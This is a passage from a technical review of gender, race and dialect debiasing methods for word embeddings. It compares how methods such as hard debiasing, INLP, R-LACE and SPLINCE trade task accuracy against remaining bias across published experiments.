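The control in the fourth row, an autoencoder not trained to remove gender, loses as much as the gender-preserving method built on it, within the spread of the results. Nearly all of that method's loss on these tasks therefore comes from rebuilding the vectors. On similarity tests, rebuilding accounted for only part of its losses.

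The size of the losses is hard to reconcile with the later GloVe study. Both studies used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 322,636 words from Wikipedia, and both ran hard debiasing with its inventors' code. On chunking, Ding and colleagues report losses of 0.0106 (roughly 1%) after retraining and 0.0653 (roughly 7%) after swapping. Shin and colleagues report a loss of 0.007%, which is more than a hundred times smaller than either.

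Shin and colleagues don't state whether they swapped the vectors or retrained the tagger, and their results suggest conflicting answers. The gender-preserving vectors did far worse than hard debiasing, which happened in the later study only with swapping. But GN-GloVe lost very little, which happened in the later study only with retraining. This mismatch between the studies seems more likely to come from differences in the taggers or the scoring than from differences in the vectors.

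### Why a tagger can do without most gender information

In English, a noun's grammar does not depend on whether people associate it with women or men. "Nurse" and "surgeon" both follow "the", take an -s in the plural and serve as the subject of a verb. Removing a gender component of 0.25 from one and −0.25 from the other leaves the features that make them nouns almost unchanged. Neighbouring words supply much of the other information a tagger uses. Even if debiasing blurred the vector for "nurse", the word "a" before it would still indicate a noun, and "to" would often indicate a verb.

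Tagging is a weak test of whether vectors keep their meaning. Shin and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge analogies that a program had completed with each set of vectors, such as "man is to woman as boss is to what?". The average rating for whether the answers made sense was 0.875 with the original vectors and 0.652 with hard debiasing. The analogies all involve gendered words, so they test the part of the vocabulary that debiasing changes most, and the ratings varied a good deal, with standard deviations above 0.12. Still, the average rating fell by about a quarter, while tagging performance fell by less than 1%.

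Pronouns could be an exception. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so it is a personal pronoun in "I saw her" and a possessive one in "her book". Equalizing "him" and "her" would average away the information that only "her" can be possessive. A retrained tagger might compensate by using the gender component to tell the two words apart. INLP and other methods that project the whole vocabulary would remove even that clue, so the tagger would have to rely on the surrounding words, which are usually enough to determine the tag.

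Names are the other likely exception, because gender is a large part of the information in a first name's vector. After INLP, the nearest neighbours of "sophia" were parts of place names, such as "hagia". This could well make it harder for a program to label Sophia as a person or a place. The GloVe vectors also ignore capital letters, so the man's name Frank and the adjective "frank" share one vector, and a male component in that vector may help a program recognise that the word is often a name.

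The 2022 results provide a little evidence on this point. One of the alternatives to JoSEC took its direction from lists of first names, among them Aisha, Emily, Carolina and Frank, so it removed something that distinguishes groups of names from one another. Its named-entity score fell by 0.01, no more than the scores of the other alternatives. Differences that small, in scores rounded to two decimals, are weak grounds for concluding that debiasing doesn't harm the recognition of names. The published tables also average over all words, and most words in newspaper text are neither pronouns nor first names. Separate scores for "her", for first names and for names that are also places would test this much better and would need no new data.

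The explanation also depends on the language. In Spanish, nouns have a grammatical gender that articles and adjectives must match, so a tagger that labels gender must distinguish masculine words from feminine ones. Shin and colleagues debiased Spanish and Korean vectors as well as English ones, but ran the tagging experiments only in English.

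## Sentiment and occupation classification

A tagger can do without most gender information, but removing it may hurt a text classifier more, because the classifier's labels can be correlated with the protected attribute. Whether a film review is favourable has little to do with gender, but men and women are unevenly spread across occupations, so a program that predicts someone's occupation from a biography can use gender as a clue. In published experiments, debiasing lowers accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 28 percentage points. This correlation explains some of that range, though less than one might expect.

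### Film reviews, where the attribute hardly matters

*From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests DeepSoftDebias on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. DeepSoftDebias replaces the single matrix used in soft debiasing with a small neural network, which has more layers for longer vectors.

The researchers took word vectors from 15 language models, debiased them for gender, race or religion, and trained a new classifier on each version. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with averages over all the models tested for each attribute.

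| Source of the vectors | Soft debiasing: gender / race / religion | DeepSoftDebias: gender / race / religion |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | +2.8 / −0.3 / +1.6 | +0.5 / +0.8 / +2.0 |
| BERT large | +1.2 / +1.0 / +1.1 | +1.8 / +2.2 / +2.8 |
| GPT-2 | – / −8.0 / −5.5 | – / −6.6 / −4.4 |
| Gemma 7B | −11.4 / −10.5 / −13.5 | −2.6 / −1.7 / −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | −4.6 / −5.7 / −4.1 | −1.0 / +0.1 / −1.8 |
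| Average | −1.8 / −2.3 / −2.7 | +0.1 / −0.4 / −0.1 |

On average, DeepSoftDebias reduced accuracy very little. Nearly all the published changes for these two methods are multiples of 0.0585 points, which is one sentence in 1,709, so the test set presumably had about that many sentences. If the classifiers before and after debiasing classified a tenth of them differently, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.8 points. Most of the gains and losses of one or two points could then be due to chance. The losses on GPT-2 are too large to be chance, and they contradict Rakshit and colleagues' statement that accuracy never fell by more than 2 or 3%.

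Soft debiasing did much worse on some of the larger models, but those losses did not come from successful debiasing. On Gemma 7B, the paper's gender bias score fell from 0.54 to 0.16, where 1 is ideal, so the vectors became more biased as well as less useful. Rakshit and colleagues blame a step that compresses the matrix of word vectors and loses information.

The paper also compares three other methods on a few of the models. INLP changed accuracy by at most about 0.6 points in either direction. Self-Debias lost about 3 points on GPT-2 and 4.5 on the larger GPT-2 XL, though its inventors designed it to change the text that a model generates, not its word vectors. These comparisons are less reliable. The figures are not multiples of 0.0585, so they probably come from a different test set, and the paper's two tables of results disagree about which model or attribute some of them belong to.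 (The table above follows the longer one.)

### Tweets, where dialect predicts sentiment

In the 2020 paper that introduced INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly dialect was correlated with sentiment. They used tweets labelled as happy or sad, based on their emojis, and as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). In every condition, half the tweets were happy and half were in AAE, but the share of happy tweets in AAE changed. In the 0.8 condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in AAE.

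The vectors in this experiment represent whole tweets and came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict the emojis in more than a billion tweets. The researchers trained a sentiment classifier on top of DeepMoji, applied INLP to the classifier's hidden layer, and retrained the final layer.

The fairness measure was the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier recognises members of a class. If it correctly labels 90% of happy tweets in African-American English (AAE) but only 60% of those in Standard American English (SAE), the gap is 0.30.

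| Share of AAE among happy tweets | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gap before INLP | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gap after INLP | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Removing dialect information lowered performance by one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, much as with the film reviews, and by 15 to 17 points when they were strongly related.

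The interpretation of these losses depends on whether the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets. The paper doesn't say outright that they did, but its results imply it. The original classifier became more accurate as the skew grew, which makes sense only if dialect was also a useful clue on the test tweets. Its reported accuracy was also 0.84, but it could not have exceeded 0.775 if the four combinations of dialect and sentiment had been equally common in the test set and the gap had been 0.45 for happy and sad tweets alike.

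### The limit set by base rates

Some loss is unavoidable if a classifier's predictions must be independent of group and the groups really differ. Zhao and Gordon proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). The argument is short. Suppose that 80 of 100 AAE tweets are happy, and that a classifier labels only 50 of them happy. It must have got at least 30 wrong. In general, if a share p of a group's tweets is happy and the classifier labels a share q happy, its error rate e in that group is at least |p − q|. Independence means that q is the same for both groups, so adding their errors gives

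e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |p₂ − q| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The two error rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates, which are the true shares of happy tweets in each group.

In the 0.8 condition, 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy. If a classifier's predictions are independent of dialect, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 0.6, the difference in base rates. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 0.30 and accuracy cannot exceed 0.70. The original classifier scored 0.84, so its predictions must have depended on dialect. INLP's 0.67 is just under the limit, but that alone does not show that the theorem explains the loss.

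Accuracy was below the ceiling in both conditions. In the 0.7 condition, where the base rates differ by 0.4, the ceiling is 0.80 but accuracy fell to 0.66. In the 0.6 condition, the ceiling is 0.90 and accuracy was 0.74 after INLP.

Even at 0.8 the ceiling does not strictly apply, because INLP does not make predictions independent of group. It only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. In this experiment, each round also trained its classifier on tweets of a single sentiment, so INLP removed dialect information among happy tweets or among sad ones. The classifier could still label more AAE tweets happy than SAE tweets. If the remaining gap of 0.15 was the same for both sentiments, it labelled about 65% of AAE tweets happy and 35% of SAE tweets. When the predicted shares differ, the same argument gives a weaker limit:

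e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − |q₁ − q₂|

Here the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so accuracy could have been as high as 0.85.

Equal true-positive rates are a different goal, and achieving them need not reduce accuracy. A classifier that labeled 76% of the tweets correctly in every combination of dialect and sentiment would have no gap, and its accuracy would be 0.76 whatever the skew. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a related point about equal error rates, which a perfect classifier can achieve even when base rates differ.

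### How much of the loss was the dialect clue

The published figures make it possible to estimate how much of INLP's loss came from giving up dialect as a clue and how much from losing information about sentiment. Let s be the share of AAE among happy tweets. If the gap is the same for happy and sad tweets, then

accuracy = balanced accuracy + (s − 0.5) × gap

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have if all four combinations were equally common, so that dialect didn't help it. The last term is the accuracy the classifier gains by using dialect on skewed data.

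| Share of AAE among happy tweets | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Dialect bonus before | Dialect bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.734 | 0.612 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.705 | 0.625 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

At 0.8, about 0.09 of the 0.17 lost was dialect bonus, which debiasing is supposed to remove, and the other 0.08 was lost sentiment information. At 0.7, lost sentiment information made up about 0.12 of the 0.15. These estimates come from figures rounded to two decimals, but the losses in balanced accuracy are too large to be rounding error.

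The sentiment loss is somewhat surprising. Among tweets that are all happy, sentiment cannot help to predict dialect, so a classifier trained on them should gain little from directions that separate happy from sad. A likely cause is running too many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues call the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary. In the 0.8 condition, they found that accuracy barely fell during the first 180 rounds while the gap shrank a lot, and that both fell faster afterwards. The reported 0.67 therefore seems to depend as much on when they stopped as on the data.

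A later comparison in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) supports this. It tested SAL, which removes the directions that covary most with the attribute, on the same task. In the 0.8 condition, removing two directions halved the gap and kept most of the accuracy. INLP reached the smallest gap but left the sentiment classifier close to random.

### The same task with a balanced test set

Several later studies kept the skew in the training tweets but removed it from the test tweets. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), happy AAE and sad SAE tweets each make up 40% of the training data, and the other two combinations 10% each. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) uses the same proportions, with 100,000 training tweets and 8,000 balanced test tweets.

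Debiasing may raise accuracy on a balanced test set rather than lower it. Both dialects have the same base rate in such a set, so Zhao and Gordon's theorem does not require a loss. A classifier that learned to rely on dialect also does worse on it. By the estimate above, the original classifier's accuracy would fall from 0.84 to about 0.70 on balanced tweets, so a debiased one could do better.

Some debiasing methods can improve accuracy. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* reports that adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to detect dialect and the classifier is trained to prevent that, can raise accuracy while reducing the gap between dialects. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) also found gains on the main task, and suggests that debiasing acts as regularisation, which keeps the classifier from fitting peculiarities of the training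 data, in this case its skew.

By the same estimate, INLP at its 2020 settings would still have lost about 8 points on balanced tweets. A method scores well on a balanced test set only if it removes dialect without removing much sentiment.

### Guessing occupations from biographies

Biographies provide a less artificial test because they keep the link between gender and occupation found on the web. The usual dataset contains nearly 400,000 short web biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Researchers calculate the true-positive-rate gap for each occupation, then square the 28 values, average them, and take the square root, so that gaps favouring women in some occupations do not cancel gaps favouring men in others.

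Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on three representations of a biography: a bag of words, which records only what words the biography contains; the sum of its words' fastText vectors; and a single vector from BERT. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with R-LACE, which searches directly for the directions whose removal best hides gender. They used BERT both as it came from its general training (frozen) and after further training to predict occupations (fine-tuned).

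| Representation and method | Accuracy, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, INLP (2020) | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| fastText vectors, INLP (2020) | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT, INLP (2020) | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Frozen BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction (2022) | 79.14 → 78.86 | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| Frozen BERT, R-LACE, 100 directions (2022) | 79.14 → 77.28 | 0.145 → 0.102 |
| Frozen BERT, INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.14 → 71.94 | 0.145 → 0.099 |
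| Fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction (2022) | 85.12 → 85.09 | 0.123 → 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 85.12 → 84.98 | 0.123 → 0.113 |

The fastText row is the closest to the static embeddings in earlier experiments. Its loss of 5.1 points is too large to be sampling error, since an accuracy score on more than 98,000 test biographies has a standard error of about 0.13 points. INLP trained 150 gender classifiers on these vectors and removed a direction for each, which was half of the space if the vectors had the usual 300 entries. A bag of words has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, so removing 100 directions takes away a tiny part of it, which may be why accuracy did not fall there. It rose by 1.9 points. The words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", and a classifier that relies less on them may have to learn more from words about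 the work.

On frozen BERT, removing a single direction with R-LACE lowered the accuracy of linear gender classifiers from 99% to 52%, about what always guessing the more common gender would achieve. Occupation accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to get the same result, and occupation accuracy fell by 7.2 points. The number of directions explains only part of this difference, since R-LACE lowered occupation accuracy by less than 2 points when it also removed 100. INLP seems to choose directions whose removal does more harm. Each round must find a new direction that still predicts gender, and once the obvious ones are gone, the rest may predict it mainly because they describe occupations that are mostly male or mostly female.

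Fine-tuned BERT lost at most 0.14 points under either method, but its gender gap hardly shrank. Its vectors probably encode occupation so strongly that removing gender information leaves most of the evidence for each occupation, including evidence that works better for one gender than the other.

### Methods that also stop nonlinear classifiers

In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM, which aim to hide an attribute from nonlinear as well as linear classifiers. They applied these methods to frozen BERT vectors of the biographies and to vectors of tweets from a DeepMoji network fine-tuned for sentiment. The tweets had the same kinds of labels as in the INLP experiment. After removing the attribute, they trained a new neural network for each task.

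| Method | Occupation accuracy, % | Occupation gap | Sentiment accuracy, % | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0.156 | 75.8 | 0.150 |
| FaRM | 55.6 | 0.073 | 73.9 | 0.071 |
| KRaM | 51.4 | 0.065 | 73.9 | 0.066 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | 72.7 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 250 kept | 70.1 | 0.106 | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 75 kept | – | – | 73.5 | 0.101 |
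| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 kept | 54.1 | 0.082 | 71.8 | 0.069 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 15 kept | – | – | 70.2 | 0.051 |
| Standard LEOPARD, 15 kept | – | – | 67.4 | 0.042 |
| Standard LEOPARD, 10 kept | 53.4 | 0.066 | – | – |

FaRM and KRaM more than halved the gap on both tasks. Both lost 1.9 points on tweets, but on biographies FaRM lost 24 points and KRaM lost 28. LEOPARD lost fewer points on biographies when it kept several hundred dimensions, though it then left more of the gap. On tweets it did no better than the other two methods, losing 4 points at a gap of about 0.07, compared with their 1.9.

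The contrast may be because gender and occupation are correlated, whereas this set of tweets is balanced for dialect and for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger don't state whether the combinations of dialect and sentiment are balanced too. But a rough calculation suggests that Zhao and Gordon's theorem, which they cite in connection with the biographies, accounts for little or none of the loss.

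With many classes, the difference in base rates becomes half the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute differences between men's and women's shares. Saillenfest and Lemberger report a sum of 0.57 for the original classifier's predictions. If those predictions reflect the true proportions, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.285 when predictions are fully independent of gender. Slightly more than half of the biographies belong to one gender, so accuracy could still reach about 87%, well above the 79.5% the classifier scored before any removal. FaRM's predictions were not fully independent of gender, so its ceiling was even higher.

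The difference between the vectors is a more likely reason for the contrast. DeepMoji had been fine-tuned for sentiment, a single distinction, and its vectors can lose a lot of information and still preserve that distinction. The frozen BERT vectors had not been trained for occupations, and the classifier had to use them to distinguish 28. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since fine-tuned BERT lost almost nothing while frozen BERT lost 7 points. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but running FaRM and KRaM on fine-tuned BERT would test the explanation directly.

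Nonlinear removal does not have to lower accuracy on biographies by 24 points, whatever caused that drop. The 2026 network by Simai and colleagues kept accuracy at about 74%.

### Protecting what the task needs

None of these methods uses the occupation labels to decide what to keep. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* does, with a method called SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version). It relies on covariance, which measures how strongly each entry of the vectors rises and falls with a label. The projection P must meet two conditions:

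P × (covariance with gender) = 0

P × (covariance with occupation) = covariance with occupation

SPLINCE uses a projection that meets two constraints. It prevents every linear classifier from detecting gender, as LEACE does, and it leaves the linear signal for occupation unchanged. Of the projections that meet both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one that moves the vectors least.

Suppose, for example, that a two-dimensional embedding has covariance (1, 0) with gender and (1, 1) with occupation. An ordinary projection replaces each vector (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂), which shrinks the covariance with occupation to (0, 1). SPLINCE replaces it with (x₂, x₂), which reduces the covariance with gender to (0, 0) and leaves the covariance with occupation at (1, 1). No projection could remove one covariance and preserve the other if both pointed the same way, because it would have to delete and keep the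 same direction.

Both results in the example contain only x₂, so SPLINCE preserves no information that the ordinary projection loses. A frozen classifier that adds the two coordinates benefits from SPLINCE because it gets 2x₂ instead of x₂, but a retrained classifier could get the same result from the ordinary projection by doubling its weight on x₂. The paper proves more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions from either. SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier stays frozen, or when regularisation discourages the large weights needed to make up for a weakened signal.

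The main experiment used regularisation. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognise biographies of professors and varied the link between being a professor and being male in the training data from none to 90% agreement. The test set had no such link. SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL by more as the link grew stronger, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and occupation where each method did worst. At 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with occupation, and SAL kept 0.1%. When the researchers made the regularisation very weak, SPLINCE's advantage over both methods vanished, as the theorem predicts.

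A second experiment removed information about a text's language (English, German or French) from a classifier of toxic comments and found the same pattern. The test sets in both experiments were balanced, so the base-rate theorem did not limit performance. On test data with the same skew as the training data, a classifier that ignores gender would lose any predictive value gender adds, even with SPLINCE.

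On all 28 occupations in their natural proportions, SPLINCE had almost nothing to add:

| Method | Accuracy, classifier frozen, % | Accuracy, classifier retrained, % | Gap, frozen, points | Gap, retrained, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 81.55 | 14.20 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 81.47 | 13.26 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 81.62 | 12.12 | 13.13 |
| SPLINCE | 81.11 | 81.64 | 12.36 | 13.27 |

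With the classifier frozen, SPLINCE beat LEACE by 0.04 points, less than the standard error of 0.13. SAL's loss of 3 points disappeared when the classifier was retrained, so it came from a mismatch between the classifier and the new vectors, like the losses of frozen taggers. All three methods removed gender linearly with almost no loss of accuracy, but left most of the gap. The paper suggests that gender and the 28 occupations are less strongly linked than in the professor experiment.

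Large language models are a more natural use for SPLINCE, because retraining their final layer is often impractical. The researchers gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured what made the next word more likely to be "he" or "she". They wanted the model to ignore stereotypes, as with "plumber", but still use gender that is part of a word's meaning, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all brought that factor to between 0.79 and 0.85, where 1 means no influence. The corresponding factor for definitional gender was originally 15.7. It fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE strengthened the model's use of definitional gender rather than just preserving it.

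In the last test, the models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, in sentences that either matched or contradicted occupational stereotypes. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three models, mostly on the sentences that contradicted stereotypes. Applying it to more layers of Llama 2 7B worsened the results. The paper's tentative explanation is that the task had 40 possible answers, so the projection had to preserve many covariances at once.

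## How much bias is left after the loss

A lower score is worth accepting only if the vectors, or the software that uses them, become less biased. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of neutral words to zero, which eliminates bias as the method measures it, but most of the stereotypes still show up in other tests on the same vectors.

### Stereotyped words still group together

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, the version of GloVe trained to concentrate most gender information in one dimension. They excluded words like "mother" and "queen", which should keep their gender. They labelled the other words male-leaning or female-leaning by their position on the he–she line in the original vectors, then tried to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

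The clustering test applied k-means, which groups points by distance without seeing any labels, to the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words. The neighbour test measured what share of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female, and correlated that share with the word's own original lean. The classifier test trained a nonlinear support vector machine on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others.

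| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | GN-GloVe, standard GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Chance is about 50% for the clusters and the classifier, so both methods left most of the pattern in place.

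Words that lean toward the same gender can still cluster together after projection removes their gender component. Suppose two female-leaning words each have a gender component of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.50 with each other. Each also has a cosine of 0.10 with a male-leaning word whose gender component is −0.25. After projection, the two female-leaning words have a cosine of 0.47 with each other and 0.17 with the male-leaning word. The groups are closer together, but a clustering program would still separate them easily. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because it shares many contexts with them.

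Gonen and Goldberg also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one set of words, such as career words, is more closely associated with male words than another set, such as family words, is. They represented the two genders by first names because the debiasing methods already handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. They tested three pairs, with the first of each expected to be closer to male names: career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. All three associations were still statistically significant in both embeddings, though science and arts only barely so after hard debiasing (p = 0.047). They report only p-values for this test, which don't measure how much the associations shrank.

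Their practical worry is a program that screens job applications. Even if its input contains no pronouns, the program can learn to favour some male-leaning words, and it will then tend to favour others because their vectors are similar.

### INLP on the same tests

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests on GloVe after 35 rounds of INLP. The clusters no longer matched gender. Their V-measure, which is zero when the clusters carry no information about the labels, fell from 100% to 0.31%. The 92.5% for hard debiasing instead measures how often the clusters match gender. If the errors are spread evenly, a V-measure of 0.31% corresponds to a match about 53% of the time, and a 92.5% match corresponds to a V-measure of about 62%. The three associations with first names were also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). A support vector machine of the kind used in 2019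 did no better than chance, although a small neural network could still recover gender.

Removing more directions is probably not the only reason for the improvement. When the researchers removed the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs, such as "he" and "she", a linear classifier still recognised gender 80.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. If each round removed more than one direction, INLP had some advantage in this comparison.

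INLP did much worse on the neighbour test. For occupations, the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. This drop of 0.118 is slightly smaller than the 0.141 drop from hard debiasing on word2vec, even though INLP removed at least 35 times as many directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues reply that the neighbour test may count legitimate similarity as bias. If scientific words originally leaned male, "chemist" will have many "male" neighbours after any debiasing that leaves it near other scientific words. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the clustering test. Among the most male-leaning words in the Google News vectors were "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", which all occur in sports reporting, and an embedding that separated them would be less useful for ordinary language tasks. Reducing the neighbour correlation to zero would therefore probably require serious damage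 to meaning. But the worry about job applications remains, because a program that scores sporting words highly will still favour men if men use those words more often, whatever the reason for the words' similarity.

### Measures that disagree about the same vectors

In *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) applied four bias measures to word2vec, fastText and GloVe before and after hard and soft debiasing. One was WEAT, with pronouns and similar words instead of names. Another, relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB), trains a classifier to tell negative words from positive ones and checks how evenly it assigns negativity to the words being tested. The embedding coherence test (ECT) ranks a list of words by closeness to the average male term and again by closeness to the average female term, then correlates the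 two rankings.

The last measure uses analogies. Each question has four word pairs: one that differs in gender by definition (gentleman–lady), one that is stereotyped (doctor–nurse) and two that are unrelated to gender. The program picks the pair whose difference is most like that between "he" and "she". The table gives results for word2vec.

| Measure | Ideal | Original | Soft debiasing | Hard debiasing |
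|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 0 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| RNSB, career and family | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.0057 | 0.0065 |
| ECT, career words | 1 | 0.714 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Analogies: definitional pair chosen | 100% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Analogies: stereotyped pair chosen | 0% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Analogies: unrelated pair chosen | 0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% |

By WEAT and ECT, hard debiasing removed nearly all the bias in career words. By RNSB, it removed none. (RNSB did improve on most of the other word lists.)

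Hard debiasing guarantees that neutral words are equally similar to both words in an equalized pair, which explains part of the disagreement. WEAT and ECT compare neutral words with the same kind of gendered terms, so a near-perfect score mostly reflects that guarantee. When Gonen and Goldberg used first names instead, they still found the associations.

The lower share of definitional answers looks more like a sign of lost meaning than of remaining bias, because the table shows that stereotyped answers also became rarer and the program chose unrelated pairs such as cat–dog more often. Fersini and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign of remaining bias. On fastText, where the effect is larger, the share of definitional answers fell from 91.1% to 82.0% with hard debiasing and to 77.7% with soft debiasing.

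Which of two methods leaves less bias can depend on the measure. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, distinguish explicit bias, where science words are closer to male terms than art words are, from implicit bias, where science words and art words still form separate groups. They tested several methods on fastText. One method, which averages each vector with a rotated copy of itself, reduced the WEAT effect from 1.30 to 0.10, but k-means still separated science words from art words with 99.8% accuracy. Another, which projects out the direction that separates science words from art words, left the WEAT effect at 0.96 but reduced the clustering accuracy to 62.9%, which is near chance for so few words.

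Both methods kept the SimLex-999 score within 0.005 of the original 0.382. But removing the implicit bias left a program hardly able to distinguish "physics" and "chemistry" from "poetry" and "dance", which is surely a loss of ordinary meaning. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in another test, on flowers and insects, noting that one might want insects to be no more unpleasant than flowers without wanting the two to be indistinguishable.

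### What happens in applications

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi tested hard debiasing, a method introduced in earlier work led by Bolukbasi, on the task of predicting people's occupations from the web biographies. They fed fixed 100-dimensional GloVe vectors to a neural network and measured the gap in true positive rate between women and men, averaged over 28 occupations. They also trained a second classifier to predict gender from the network's internal representation of each biography.

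| Input to the network | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and widened the gap by 31%, based on the figures in the paper's table (its text gives 20%). Strong debiasing applies the projection to every word, including "he" and "she", so both words in an equalized pair get the same vector. It narrowed the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs. Some occupations also have only a few dozen test biographies for one gender, which by a rough estimate gives each average gap a standard error of almost 0.01. The difference of 0.05 between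 the two versions' gaps is too large to be explained by that sampling error.

Prost and colleagues suggest that hard debiasing made gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components act as noise that partly hides the signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing removes this noise and keeps the signal. The researchers showed that gendered words alone separate male and female biographies cleanly, while all the words together do not. But their evidence concerns averages over a whole biography, and the network could already give extra weight to individual words. Its accuracy at predicting gender rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, which suggests that it was finding most of the signal before debiasing.

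Strong debiasing needed both of its steps. Projection alone widened the gap to 0.103, while giving each pair a common vector without projection narrowed it to 0.080. After projection alone, "he" and "she" still differ along other directions, which the network can use.

Debiasing can also close a gender gap by making a program's answers equally wrong for men and women. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) tested programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A person prepared a meal", for example, implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal". Across nearly 2,000 such sentences, a program using GloVe put the average probability that the "he" version followed at 88%, and the "she" version at 31%. After INLP, both figures were 87%.

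INLP did better when the second sentence named an occupation, such as doctor or nurse. The difference between the program's average answers for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations fell from 0.216 to 0.050. That is no larger than the difference that dividing the occupations at random would be likely to produce. Hard debiasing reduced the difference only to 0.159, and GN-GloVe raised it to 0.320.

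Debiasing for several attributes at once barely reduced bias in applications. Cheng and colleagues trained a toxic-comment classifier on their debiased Reddit vectors and added up how much its false positive and false negative rates differed across groups. Before debiasing, the totals were 1.27 for gender, 0.64 for race and 0.37 for religion. Their method, JoSEC, changed them by −0.05, +0.02 and +0.02, and none of the four alternatives changed any total by more than 0.05. JoSEC had increased the average distance between group words and stereotyped words in the vectors themselves for all three attributes. It had also lowered named-entity F1 by 0.02 when the debiased vectors replaced the originals, so a user of this classifier would have accepted that loss for almost no gain in fairness.

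### Whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in the application

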